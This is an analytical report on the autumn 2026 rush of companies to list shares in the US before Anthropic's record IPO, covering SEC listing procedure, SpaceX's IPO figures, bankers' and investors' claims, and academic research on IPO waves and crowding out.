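# The autumn 2026 rush to list shares in the US before Anthropic

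## How a US listing works, and the events of June to December 2026

Anthropic is the American company that makes the AI model and chatbot Claude. Private investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026. SpaceX is Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, and since February 2026 it has also owned xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. The two companies held the two largest initial public offerings (IPOs) ever, SpaceX in June 2026 and Anthropic in November. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange.

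On 31 August, Bloomberg named several much smaller companies that were hurrying to sell shares in the US before Anthropic's offering took investors' money and attention. They included Nscale, a British operator of data centres for AI, Aggreko, which rents out power generators, and Oura Health, which makes a ring that tracks sleep and heart rate. By late October, many of the technology companies waiting to list had postponed. The rush raises three separate questions: whether Anthropic's plans set it off (the natural reading), whether companies gained by listing early, and whether a giant listing reduces demand for others at all. The procedure for listing in the US narrows the possible answers to the first.

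### From the draft to the first trade

A company that wants to list hires banks and sends a draft registration document to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, which reviews it before the public can see it. This is called a confidential filing. Anthropic filed on 1 June and announced it the same day. The filing, Anthropic (2026) wrote, "gives us the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review, and the company had not yet set a price or a number of shares. A company that has filed does not have to list, or to tell the public that it has filed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) gave the only date available that day, reporting that the debut could come as soon as the autumn.

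SEC staff read the draft and send back written comments. They may ask how the company counts its revenue or why it gives a certain risk so little space. The company answers and amends the draft, and this repeats until the staff have no more comments. The first comments usually take about four weeks, and the whole review two or three months. The staff check what the company discloses but do not judge whether the shares are worth buying.

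Next the company publishes its prospectus, the registration document that describes its accounts and risks (form S-1, or F-1 for many foreign companies). According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the prospectus and every earlier draft must be public at least 15 days before the roadshow, when the company and its banks present the offering to investors and collect orders. SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mega IPOs on the way* (2026), and Free Malaysia Today's *Anthropic confidentially files for US IPO* (2026) gave 4 June as the target for its roadshow, which was the minimum 15 days later. SpaceX then said on its investor website that it would set the final price on 11 June and begin trading on 12 June. It took 23 days to go from publication to trading, and Anthropic later took 24.

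The first public version of a prospectus usually leaves the price blank. An amendment filed around the start of the roadshow adds a price range, which shows investors roughly what the company thinks it can get. The range is not binding. Anthropic's last range was $70 to $78 a share, and it sold its shares at $83. SpaceX gave a fixed price of $135 instead of a range, as Fortune (2026) reported on 3 June.

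During the roadshow the banks keep an order book, a list of who wants how many shares and at what price. Orders for SpaceX shares came to more than $250 billion, roughly three and a half to four times the value of the shares on offer, according to The Star's *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026). Such figures overstate demand, because investors who expect to receive only a fraction of their order ask for more than they want. Banks therefore also consider who placed the orders, and tend to favour long-only investors, funds that buy shares to hold them, over hedge funds that may sell within days.

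On the evening before trading starts, the company and the banks set the offer price, which investors in the IPO pay for their shares. The next day the shares trade at the market price. SpaceX's offer price was $135, and Outlook Business reported that its shares closed their first day at $161.50, almost 20% higher. That gain, about $14.7 billion on the 555.6 million shares in the basic offering, went to the investors who had got shares the evening before, and none of it went to the company. The company's benefit from listing early therefore depends on the offer price, while the IPO investors' benefit depends on how the shares trade afterwards.

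Founders, staff and early backers usually cannot sell at once because they sign a lock-up, a promise to the banks to hold their shares for a set time, most often 180 days. SpaceX's insiders could sell some shares sooner, eight weeks after its debut. On 5 August Fortune (2026) reported that investors were bracing for those sales later that week, with the stock already down by about half from its June peak. A lock-up delays part of the supply of shares, so a listing can push the market down a second time when the lock-up ends.

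### Speeding up, waiting and withdrawing

A company can save the most time before its prospectus is public. It can answer the SEC quickly and sound out large investors in private, so that the roadshow can be brief. Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches IPOs, took SpaceX's short roadshow as a possible sign that big investors had already committed. A company still cannot shorten the 15 days. The drawbacks of rushing are harder to measure. Investors have less time to study the company, and it may have to sell shares before a good quarter appears in its accounts.

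The arithmetic matters for the August queue. Suppose a company had finished its SEC review by 31 August and published its prospectus the next day. Its roadshow could start on 16 September, and at SpaceX's pace its shares would trade on 24 September. A company that had sent the SEC nothing by then would still have had months of review ahead of it, and would have struggled to beat Anthropic to market at all. So the news about Anthropic in late August could move the dates of companies that were already well prepared. It could hardly have made an unprepared company decide to list. (Anthropic's announcement of 1 June came early enough to do more than that, at least for a company with its accounts in order.)

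The calendar also pushes companies to list in the autumn, so September would have been somewhat crowded even without a giant IPO coming. An IPO window, a period when market conditions and the calendar allow new listings to be sold, normally opens after Labor Day in early September and closes around Thanksgiving in late November. Accounting rules shorten it further, because a US company's latest figures must be less than 135 days old when the SEC clears the offering. Figures to the end of June therefore expire in the second week of November. Anthropic ran into this limit. Its October prospectus had accounts for the first half of the year (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*), and its final one had accounts to the end of September.

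Waiting does the least harm at the confidential stage, when outsiders may never learn of the delay. The company pays its lawyers and auditors for longer and may have to update its figures, but it has disclosed nothing to rivals. How much the delay hurts depends mostly on how badly the company needs the money. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's main rival, had reportedly aimed for September and then said it did not expect to go public until 2027. According to Primack, it was said to be raising another $30 billion privately in the meantime. Nscale was less able to wait. Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026) reported that Nscale must find at least $30 billion itself to build the data centres it has promised Anthropic under a $44.6 billion contract.

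A delay does more harm once the prospectus is public, because competitors and customers can read the accounts, and investors who see a company hesitate will ask why when it returns. The company can still cut the price, sell fewer shares or stop. Investors can also back out, since their orders do not bind them until the SEC has cleared the offering and the banks confirm the sale. A company that gives up altogether asks the SEC to withdraw the registration. IPO Monitor, a site that tracks filings, uses "withdrawn" for both postponed and cancelled listings, so readers can learn little from it about a company's motive. The company and the banks sign at the offer price in the evening, and after that only exceptional events can undo the sale.

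A company that withdraws its IPO has spent money on lawyers and auditors, usually some millions of dollars, for nothing. Its banks lose more relative to what they hoped to earn, because their fee comes out of the money raised. SpaceX paid $500 million, or 0.67% of its base offering, while fees on smaller IPOs can reach 7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs Generate About $1.05 Billion in Fees* (2026). At that top rate, a company raising $500 million would pay its banks $35 million, but they would get nothing if it cancelled the sale. Bankers who advise companies to hurry therefore have a financial interest in the sale going ahead.

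### Why SpaceX's IPO has two totals

The money a company raises in an IPO, called its proceeds, differs from its valuation, which is the price of all its shares together. SpaceX's offer price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, but it sold only about 4% of its shares in the basic offering. orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* reproduces the cover of the final prospectus, which lists 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, so the proceeds were $75 billion.

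The larger total includes the over-allotment option, also known as the greenshoe: the banks' right to sell extra shares, usually up to 15%. In practice the banks sell the extra shares at the start, before they own them. If the price then rises, they use the option and buy the missing shares from the company at the offer price. If it falls, they buy them in the market instead, which props the price up. SpaceX gave its banks 30 days to decide and paid them no commission on these shares. The price rose, and the banks took the full amount:

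| | Shares | At $135 each |
|---|---|---|
| Basic offering | 555.56 million | $75.00 billion |
| Over-allotment (15%) | 83.33 million | $11.25 billion |
| Total | 638.89 million | $86.25 billion |

The total often appears as $86.2 billion. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives a third figure, $85.7 billion, and labels it gross proceeds, apparently by mistake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $81.34 Billion Offering Price Trails SpaceX's Gross Proceeds* (2026) cites SpaceX's later quarterly report, which shows that $85.675 billion was the amount left after $575 million of commissions and costs. Adding those back gives $86.25 billion.

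The same ambiguity affects the previous record, Saudi Aramco's 2019 IPO. Saini and Basil listed it at $25.6 billion, while Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026) put it at $29.4 billion, 15% more. The ambiguity also affects which company holds the record now. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compared Anthropic's $81.3 billion with SpaceX's $75 billion. The comparison is fair because both figures leave out the extra shares, but SpaceX finally raised more than $81.3 billion. Anyone adding up the year's IPOs has to use one method throughout.

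### Why the order of listings could matter

The fear behind the rush is that one very large share sale will reduce the money or attention available to others, an effect called crowding out. Constellation Research's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* argued in June that there was "only so much capital to go around" and that a company coming third, after two other giants, would be poorly placed to raise it. Fortune (2026), reporting from SpaceX's debut, raised the question of whether there would still be money for Anthropic and then OpenAI. Both articles were about the giants. The argument applies to a small company only if the large sales affect the funds that might buy its shares.

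Most such funds keep only a small part of their assets in cash. A manager who wants a large piece of Anthropic can spend cash that might have gone into a smaller IPO, or sell shares the fund already holds. Index funds have no such choice, because they copy a set list of shares. *SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026) described a new Nasdaq rule under which SpaceX would join the Nasdaq-100 index after only 15 trading days, so funds tracking the index would have to buy it. Index funds hold almost no spare cash, so they pay for a new company's shares by selling a little of everything else on the list. A newly listed company outside the index is affected only indirectly, if the listed companies that investors compare it with get cheaper.

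Time is also scarce. A fund's analyst has a week or two to read a prospectus of several hundred pages, build a forecast and meet the management, so an analyst busy with Anthropic may skip a maker of rings or a supplier of generators. The banks are short of time too. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led both giant offerings, each of which involved 22 banks.

The largest IPOs can be measured against the whole stock market or against the amount IPOs usually raise. interactive investor's *SpaceX IPO* (2026) estimated that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI together might raise $200 billion, or 0.35% of the value of the S&P 500, the index of large US companies. That is half the 0.7% reached at the peak of the dotcom boom. Renaissance Capital pointed out that SpaceX alone was seeking more than all the IPOs of 2024 and 2025 had raised together. The first comparison is the better guide if any holder of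 US shares will sell a few to buy a promising new one, in which case the largest IPOs should take little money away from others. The second is better if new listings depend on a limited group of funds that study IPOs. Part of SpaceX's money probably came from outside that group, since it reportedly reserved up to 30% of the shares for private individuals. A successful giant IPO may also increase demand for new shares and so help the companies that list after it.

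Even if crowding out is real, going first gives only partial protection. A company that lists in September raises its money at a price that Anthropic's later sale can't change. But its new shareholders are still exposed in November, when other funds may be selling such holdings to pay for Anthropic shares.

### Chronology

- **1 June 2026:** Anthropic announces its confidential filing.
- **12 June:** SpaceX's shares begin trading, after an IPO at $135 a share.
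- **31 August:** Bloomberg reports that several companies are hurrying to list before Anthropic.
- **September and October:** Many of the technology companies postpone.
- **26 October:** Anthropic publishes its prospectus.
- **19 November:** Anthropic's shares begin trading and close at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).
- **3 December:** News reports say that Nscale has moved its IPO to 2027, with March the likeliest month.

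## What bankers and investors said about the rush

The main account of a race to list before Anthropic is Bailey Lipschultz and Anthony Hughes's Bloomberg article of 31 August 2026. Advisor Perspectives reprinted a shortened version. 杨's *Anthropic超级IPO在即，美国IPO市场掀起“抢跑潮”* is a fuller account in Chinese that includes two more bankers and a set of share returns.

Bloomberg expected Anthropic to publish its prospectus within weeks and to raise at least as much as SpaceX had. Other companies were trying to fit their own offerings around it after Labor Day, 7 September. Bloomberg named seven:

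| Company | Business | Plan reported on 31 August | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggreko | Temporary power | Could list before Anthropic | Public in August |
| CoVolt Power | Solar power and battery storage | Could list before Anthropic | Public in August |
| Oura Health | Health-tracking rings | Could raise billions, as soon as September | Public in early September |
| SB Energy | Digital infrastructure, backed by SoftBank | To raise more than $5 billion | Public in early September |
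| Nscale | Cloud computing for AI | Already briefing fund managers | Public by 18 September |
| Inspire Brands | Restaurant chains, including Dunkin' | Possibly before the November elections | None reported |
| Switch | Data centres | As soon as November | Confidential in August |

The September filings came after the article. Renaissance Capital recorded the filings by Oura and SB Energy, and *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reported Nscale's.

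Bloomberg's most direct evidence came from unnamed people it described only as familiar with the preparations. They said some companies and their owners were struggling to get the attention of long-term investors and sovereign wealth funds (which invest a state's money) with Anthropic's IPO so close. Such people would know whether a fund had agreed to a meeting, but they would know less about why it had refused one. A fund manager who doesn't like a company could use Anthropic's IPO as a polite excuse.

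The complaint, if accurate, also weakens the case for hurrying. The funds were already looking elsewhere in August, before Anthropic had published anything, so listing in September would not have avoided the problem. A company might have done better to wait until Anthropic had finished.

Bloomberg's figures showed that the 14 sizeable companies that listed in the month before SpaceX had lost a weighted average of 9.5%. According to 杨, all US IPOs of 2026 had returned a weighted average of 5.6%, while the S&P 500 had gained 13%. The 16 companies that had raised $1 billion or more were up 4.2%, and six of the ten largest offerings traded below their offer price. However, the S&P 500 had risen 5.4% from its July low and the Nasdaq-100 more than 8%, which gave companies a decent reason to sell shares in September whatever Anthropic did.

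### The four named bankers

Rob Stowe runs equity capital markets, the business of selling new shares, for Barclays in the Americas. He expected "a very busy September and creeping into October", with offerings concentrated in a few periods. He cited the Federal Reserve's mid-September meeting and the early November elections as obstacles. Doug Adams, who co-heads the same business worldwide at Citigroup, forecast that at least six companies would each raise over $1 billion between Labor Day and the election. He said large companies were considering when a listing suited them as well as market conditions.

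Eddie Molloy of Morgan Stanley said that "non-thematic IPOs have been trickier". So much money was going into AI infrastructure, aerospace and defence that small and mid-sized companies in other industries found it harder to interest investors. J.D. Moriarty of Bank of America said his bank would advise a smaller company to be more careful, because investors had so many big offerings to choose from that they would probably ignore it.

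None of the four said in these remarks that a client had moved its listing date because of Anthropic. Stowe attributed the cluster of listings to the calendar, and a small company that followed Moriarty's advice would be more likely to wait than to hurry. The claim that Anthropic caused the rush therefore rests on the unnamed sources and the reporters' own interpretation.

Investors who spoke to the trade publication ION Analytics at about the same time disagreed with the bankers about which companies would suffer. In *Anthropic leads pack of IPO issuers racing to price listings before US midterms*, one investor thought small IPOs with a specialised following would still find buyers, but larger ones that needed a broad range of funds might not. ION Analytics put Oura and Inspire Brands in the larger group. Another investor expected companies with an AI angle, such as Nscale, to struggle to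 stand out next to Anthropic, which is nearly the reverse of Molloy's view. A third said some companies might have to accept lower valuations. Only a lawyer who works on share sales described the race itself, speaking of a fear that "there may be nothing left" after SpaceX and Anthropic and expecting other companies to hurry to list first.

The bankers' jobs affect how far to trust them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley was working on Anthropic's IPO by 21 August, and Citigroup was about to join, according to AskFuzz's summary of another press report. Citigroup also ranked first in Bloomberg's table of US IPO business for the year, mostly because of SpaceX. With fees at stake, Adams had a motive to forecast a busy autumn, and Molloy's remark about money flowing to AI helped advertise an offering his bank was selling. Moriarty's caution deserves more weight because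 it could lose his bank business, even if only the smaller fees. All four were well placed to know which companies were meeting which funds, but they are less reliable on why a company hurried, especially when their own bank had advised it to.

### Other reasons to hurry

The deadline that bankers and investors mentioned most to ION Analytics was the midterm elections of 3 November. They feared disputed results, long court cases and impulsive decisions by President Trump if his party did badly. By ION's count, companies had only 42 working days between the end of the summer break and the vote. One investor, however, knew of several high-quality companies that were waiting until late November, December or early 2027.

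Interest rates were another worry. The yield on 30-year US government bonds had reached 5.3% on 17 August, and ION Analytics thought the Federal Reserve was likely to raise its rate in September. Higher rates make bonds more attractive and reduce what investors will pay for profits far in the future, which is when most AI companies expect to earn theirs. Bloomberg also said higher-than-expected inflation might persuade companies to go ahead with their IPOs. A company that expects conditions to worsen has a reason to sell shares now, even if no giant IPO is coming.

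Another reason to list was the need for money. Before SpaceX's debut, Goldman Sachs chief executive David Solomon bluntly told companies that use a lot of capital to "take the capital" while it was available, according to Banking Dive. That advice suits a bank that sells shares, but the need was real. 金融界's *全球IPO超级闸门即将开启! Anthropic剑指千亿美元融资 Oura与唐恩都乐母公司排队敲钟* (2026) listed Nscale, Switch, SB Energy and Anthropic as companies that urgently needed public investors' money to build AI infrastructure. It contrasted them with Oura and Inspire Brands, consumer businesses with steadier cash flow. The need for capital can therefore explain the data-centre companies' listings better than Oura's.

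A rush to list in September is not in itself a sign of crowding out, since some companies also hurried to list in autumn 2025, when no IPO of Anthropic's size was coming. Clay Hale of Wells Fargo described that season's timetable to Bloomberg as "juggling the Jewish holidays, Q3 close, financials getting stale mid-November" (reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, 2025). IFR, a magazine for bankers, reported that some companies were bringing forward listings planned for 2026. One of them, the Japanese payments company PayPay, had hired its banks only in early August and hoped to list by the end of the year.

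Lise Buyer, whose firm Class V Group advises companies on going public, rejected the idea of a race. She told Bloomberg's television programme on deals two days after Labor Day that "nobody is particularly trying to time around Anthropic" because timing "is always uncertain", according to ZeroLive's *AI-Driven IPO Wave Set to Accompany Anthropic Listing*. She said most companies were busy getting their figures in order. Buyer hears from the companies themselves, which the bankers hardly mentioned in their quoted remarks, but she can't speak for every company waiting to list.

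### The filing dates

Anthropic's IPO date was uncertain. On 27 March, Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) gave October as the earliest month. In late August, now財經's *美股IPO丨Anthropic擬下月上旬公布招股書*, citing the news site The Information, put the prospectus after Labor Day and the IPO in late September or early October. The plan had slipped by 5 September, when a Reuters report in Gulf Times' *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026) said marketing would start in mid-October at the earliest and the listing would finish days before the election.

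To list before Anthropic on the late-August timetable, a company had to publish its prospectus by about the end of August, as Aggreko and CoVolt did. Renaissance Capital recorded Aggreko's filing in the last week of the month, and at SpaceX's pace of 23 days its shares would have started trading in the third week of September. Oura and SB Energy filed in early September, so at the same pace they would have started trading late that month, at about the same time as Anthropic. Nscale's filing pointed to a listing on about 12 October, which was too late to precede Anthropic on the August timetable but early enough on the new one. Switch sent its draft to the SEC only in August and was aiming for November, so it was very unlikely to have been trying to list before Anthropic, which was due in October.

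Inspire Brands is the only company whose listing date may have moved earlier in those weeks. On 25 August 金融界 reported that it might list at the end of the year at the earliest, or in early 2027. Six days later Bloomberg reported that it might list before the election, and linked the earlier date to the election. The dates may differ only because the two reports had different sources.

More of these dates fit a rush to list before the election than a rush to list before Anthropic. Every company except Switch could hope to finish by election day, 3 November, but only Aggreko and CoVolt were clearly early enough to list before Anthropic on the timetable expected in August. After 5 September the dates no longer help distinguish the two explanations, because Anthropic was by then aiming to list in the last days before the election.

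Nscale's contract to supply Anthropic with computing power gave it a further reason to list quickly, because it now had a large customer to show investors and a very expensive building programme to pay for. It filed within weeks of signing the contract. Having Anthropic as a customer may well have hurried Nscale more than having to compete with Anthropic for investors' money.

The filings also showed less of a rush than the headlines suggested. On 30 August Renaissance Capital counted about a dozen sizeable offerings in its active pipeline and said the autumn list was building more slowly than expected. Filings picked up the following week. Renaissance Capital was surprised that they included Oura and the cosmetics company Wella, because two consumer companies that had listed in July had already fallen below their offer prices.

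Anthropic's plans could still have influenced other companies' timing more slowly. The March report gave them five months' notice, enough for a company with good accounts to complete an SEC review. A company that decided in April to be ready by early September to avoid Anthropic's listing would have filed on about the same dates as one concerned only with the election.

### Warnings from the spring

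Worry about giant IPOs predates the August queue. On 18 March, Stanford (2026) set out two scenarios in *Mega IPOs Could Threaten 2026 IPO Class*, written for PitchBook, which collects data on private investment. Its intended readers were venture capital funds, which back young companies and get much of their money back when those companies list.

In the "catalyst" scenario, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic list successfully and show that public investors will buy shares in risky companies that lose money. A loss of $1 billion a year would look ordinary next to OpenAI's. Venture funds would then put more money into companies close to listing, and the few that had already started the process could set off a rush of filings. Stanford thought that even in this scenario, other companies might have to sell their shares too cheaply because so much money would go to the three largest.

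The "distraction" scenario starts from the same listings. The giants absorb money and attention, and their shares may swing widely, particularly when lock-ups end. Other companies wait for calmer markets, so the IPO market doesn't open broadly until 2027. At worst, investors receive the giants badly. Stanford's example was WeWork, the office-rental company, which cancelled its IPO in September 2019 after investors balked at its losses and debts. New listings slowed to a halt over the next few months, though he noted that the pandemic soon became a factor too.

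Stanford expected the distraction to make companies wait, and did not predict a race to list first. His table put Anthropic's IPO at $25 billion, less than a third of what it eventually raised.

In April, more than half a dozen analysts and other experts gave Reuters similar warnings, saying that SpaceX would take an outsized share of investors' demand (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital said that such an IPO could "suck up the oxygen in the market", as he thought Facebook's had in 2012. Companies were by then hurrying to get ahead of SpaceX, but ION Analytics found they had other reasons too, including fears for the economy and a lull in market swings as hopes rose for an end to the Iran war. In May, an analyst at the research firm IPOX told Reuters that "some companies have accelerated their IPO plans" because of SpaceX. That statement is more explicit than anything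 the named bankers said about Anthropic in August, though it also came from an observer rather than a company.

Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, drew the opposite practical conclusion. He told Bloomberg Television in early June that 2026 was "a terrible year to go public". The Next Web's *Databricks CEO calls 2026 “a terrible year to go public”* explained the remark by the limited sums that institutions can put into new shares, but that reasoning seems to be largely the website's own. Databricks, which private investors valued at $134 billion, could easily afford to wait because it had raised more than $4 billion in December and was generating cash. In the interview transcript, *Databricks CEO*, Ghodsi (2026) also argued that private investors would soon be unable to put money into the giants, leaving plenty for companies that stayed private. If he is right, a giant listing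 makes it easier for other companies to raise private money while they wait. His remark shows that at least one large company chose not to list that year, though a chief executive who has made that choice has an obvious reason to call it a bad time.

Cambridge Associates' *Do Mega-IPOs From Companies Like SpaceX, OpenAI, and Anthropic…* argued that the market as a whole should cope with the largest offerings, but that they might crowd out smaller ones for a while. The investment adviser cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies would sell about $600 billion of shares in 2026, less than 1% of the value of the US stock market. Smaller offerings might still suffer because investors can take only so much risk and study only so many companies at once. This seems the most sensible of the spring forecasts, partly because it does not depend on the whole market running short of money.

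### The case that giants bring others in

Semafor wrote on 9 June that IPOs are "famously momentum-driven", meaning that companies list when they see others doing it. When the banks reported their results in July, JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said that the high-profile deals seemed to be "begetting more activity", and Solomon said that Goldman Sachs had its largest backlog of work in five years. Axios' *Wall Street banks reap windfall from stock and debt sales* (2026) reported both remarks along with the fees that had lifted the two banks' shares to record highs. The backlog is better evidence than optimism because it consists of signed or expected work, but it includes more than IPOs, and clients can still postpone.

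In *Market IPO launchpad can accomodate 5 SpaceXes*, Reuters columnist Gandel, who had no fees at stake, compared 2026 with earlier booms. He concluded that the market could absorb Anthropic and OpenAI and still have room, though a sharp fall in share prices would stop new listings. He was writing in mid-June, when SpaceX traded over 40% above its offer price, before the stock fell steeply that summer.

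Seven companies raised $3.0 billion in US IPOs in July 2026, compared with eight companies and $4.0 billion in July 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). SpaceX's success had not led many other companies to list. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, raised about $26.5 billion that month by selling shares to American investors for the first time. Investors put money into another very large AI-related sale while putting no more than usual into ordinary IPOs. One summer month is too little to settle the matter, but it fits Molloy's description better than it fits a general shortage of capital.

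### Forecasts to check

Several of these people committed themselves to predictions that events could prove wrong:

| Date | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Stanford, PitchBook | Little IPO activity until the second half of 2026, possibly after SpaceX |
| 31 August | Stowe, Barclays | A very busy September, continuing into October |
| 31 August | Adams, Citigroup | Six or more IPOs above $1 billion each between Labor Day and the election |
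| 31 August | Fazeli and Wu, Bloomberg Intelligence | About 30 US biotech IPOs in 2026 |
| Early September | A banker quoted by ION Analytics | No more than six or seven sizeable European IPOs in the quarter |
| 6 September | Renaissance Capital | Up to eight launches in the week after Labor Day |

Stanford was wrong about the spring, when 14 sizeable companies listed in the month before SpaceX. Adams made the most precise forecast about the rush itself. A fair count would include only companies that completed their sales between 8 September and 2 November, and would exclude the over-allotment option. Anthropic would not count toward his forecast because it set its price on 18 November, after that period.

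The busy October that Stowe expected did not happen, at least for technology companies. On 5 October, Grice (2026) reported in *Since SpaceX's debut, hopes of a blockbuster IPO season have ground to a halt* that listings had lost momentum. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-компании испугались биржи* (2026), Reuters had found by 22 October that Anthropic was the only company still waiting to list that autumn. Reuters now expected it to list in mid-November, after the election that many companies had hoped to avoid.

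## Academic research on why listings cluster and whether large ones hurt others

US IPOs have long come in waves, with 845 companies going public in 1996 and only 87 in 2002. Economists have several explanations for this, most of which don't depend on companies racing each other to list. Other studies measure how a new listing affects the shares of companies already on the market, which is the closest academic test of crowding out. Nearly all their data come from a time when no US company had sold close to $75 billion of shares, so the results need some scaling to apply to SpaceX or Anthropic.

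### Going public as an option

The owners of a private company can choose when to list, but they can do it only once. Pástor and Veronesi (2005), in *Rational IPO Waves*, treated this choice as an option, like the right to buy a share at a fixed price before a certain date. Waiting costs the company the profits it could have earned by investing the new money. But once the owners list, they give up the chance to list in a better market, and the company can't undo its investment if conditions get worse.

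In their model, three changes lead owners to stop waiting. Investors may accept lower returns, and so pay more for the same profits. Expected profits may rise across the economy. Or investors may become less certain how profitable new companies will be. That uncertainty raises their average value because growth compounds, so an unexpectedly good company gains more value than an unexpectedly bad one loses.

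A backlog of private companies is usually waiting for one of these changes, and when conditions improve enough, many list at once. Pástor and Veronesi simulated an economy in which exactly one new company appeared each month. The simulation still produced months with more than 30 IPOs and stretches of up to six years with none.

They then tested the model on US data from 1960 to 2002, which contained 16 waves lasting between one month and 21. The market had risen faster than usual before 13 of them. Four to six months before a wave began, share prices were rising at an average annual rate of 31%, compared with 0.5% in the three months after a wave ended. With only 16 waves, the slowdown afterwards could be chance, but in a regression on all the quarters, returns also tended to be lower just after a quarter with many IPOs. Market gains had a modest effect on the number of listings. When the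 market rose one percentage point a month faster in one quarter, the number of IPOs in the next quarter was higher by about 4% of the average.

High share prices alone did not predict more IPOs. Pástor and Veronesi attribute this to companies listing while prices are rising, which leaves few still waiting to list once prices are high.

In the model, one listing cannot crowd out another, because investors always have enough money to pay a fair price. The model also shows that companies filing in the same fortnight may all be reacting to the same rise in share prices rather than to one another.

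Higher interest rates discourage companies from listing by lowering share prices, but they also make it more expensive to delay a profitable investment. In *Interest Rates and Initial Public Offerings* (2004), Jovanovic and Rousseau found that the relation between rates and IPO investment changes direction, both in their model and in the data. An expected rate rise, like the one investors feared in August 2026, therefore does not always give companies a reason to list sooner.

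### Listing now or waiting: an example

Suppose a company could sell its shares today at $50 each. A giant in a related business will list in three months, and its IPO is equally likely to go well or badly. The company could then sell at $60 if the IPO goes well, but at only $40 if it goes badly. Waiting costs $2 a share because the company has to delay its investments. All amounts are in today's money, and the owners care only about the average result.

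| | Giant does well | Giant does badly | Average, less $2 for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| List now | $50 | $50 | $50 (no waiting cost) |
| Wait, and have to sell | $60 | $40 | $48 |
| Wait, with private money available | $60 | $46 | $51 |

Two companies with the same business and the same view of the market should make different choices if only one of them can refuse to sell. The company that will have to sell in three months whatever happens should list now. The other should wait, because it could turn down $40 a share and raise money privately on terms worth $46 a share to its owners.

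However, the advantage of waiting disappears if the delay costs $3 a share instead of $2, or if the owners think the giant's chance of success is below about 43%. It also shrinks in a calm market. If the two possible prices were $55 and $45, even the company with private money would average only $48.50 by waiting, so it should list at once.

In the example, crowding out reduces the $60. If the giant does well but takes so much of investors' money that the company would get less than $58 by waiting, listing now is better. The discount has to exceed 3.3% to change the decision, a rough standard for judging the price effects researchers have measured.

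### What companies learn from earlier IPOs

The company in the example learns something by waiting. Altı's *IPO Market Timing* (2005) explains how that information gets into an IPO's price and why good news spreads more readily than bad.

Some large investors know more than others about a factor that affects many companies, such as future demand for a new technology. An investor with good news can bid high in the first IPO, which reveals the news to everyone, or bid low, keep the news private and use it to buy shares in later IPOs cheaply. A high offer price therefore shows that the news is good, because no sensible investor would knowingly overpay. A low price could mean either that the news is bad or that informed investors are hiding good news.

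Uninformed investors are at less of a disadvantage after a high price, so it costs later companies less to sell shares to them. In Altı's main simulation, a high price in the first round led to about 23 times as many IPOs as a low one. By the tenth round, the ratio had fallen to about two. These figures depend on Altı's assumptions, and doubling the expected number of informed investors raised the first ratio to 69. The exact ratios are less useful than the general pattern that companies respond most strongly to the earliest IPOs in a wave.

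In this model, the companies most likely to need money soon go first. The others save money by letting those companies find out what investors will pay. Some that list later have little use for the cash they raise and keep it.

Lowry and Schwert (2002), in *IPO Market Cycles*, found a similar pattern in US data. More companies went public after periods in which new shares had jumped on their first day. In the 2000 working-paper version, they estimated the size of the effect from monthly figures, allowing for the number of IPOs in recent months. Between 1985 and 1997, when an average month had about 32 IPOs, a first-day gain ten percentage points higher than usual was followed by four or five extra IPOs the next month. More companies filed, and there was some evidence that fewer withdrew.

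They also split the first-day gain into parts. One part reflects what the banks learned from investors before the sale, which shows up when the offer price ends above or below the original range. That part predicted new filings, while the surprise on the first day of trading had no reliable effect on them. By this measure, Anthropic's IPO was good news for companies still waiting, since its $83 offer price was 12% above the middle of its last range. SpaceX never gave a range, so other companies had to judge demand from reports of its order book.

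Two further results bear on whether companies benefit from hurrying. Companies did not get through registration any faster after a run of strong IPOs, and on one measure they took longer. The average first-day gain when a company filed also did not predict how cheaply it would later have to sell its own shares.

Researchers disagree about which companies go first. In *Strategic Waiting in the IPO Markets* (2011), Çolak and Günay argued that good companies have a reason to let weaker ones test the market, because a failed IPO costs money and damages a company's reputation, while a successful one gives everyone else free information. Chemmanur and He, by contrast, found in *IPO Waves, Product Market Competition, and the Going Public Decision* that companies that listed early in a wave were later more profitable than those that listed late. In their theory, a company may list even when it has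 enough cash, because a competitor that lists first could use the money it raises to take the company's customers.

Only this last theory describes a real race, and that race is between competitors in the same industry. It could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI watched each other, but it hardly explains why a company that makes rings would want to list before Anthropic.

Yung, Colak and Wang, in *Cycles in the IPO market*, added that the quality of companies going public varies more in booms, when good investment opportunities lead many more companies to list. The average return of companies that listed in a busy period may therefore reflect a few very good or very bad ones more than their timing.

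### Whether new shares lower the prices of others

*Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?* (Braun and Larrain, 2009) provides the most direct evidence on crowding out. It covers 254 IPOs in 22 emerging markets between 1989 and 2002. Each raised more than $20 million and was the only IPO of that size in its country that month, which made its effect easier to isolate.

Their theory is about risk. Investors hold a mixture of shares, and a large new one changes the mixture. If it tends to rise and fall with shares they already own, they now have more of the same risk and will pay less for those older shares. In one version of the theory, the price change of an existing share *i* is

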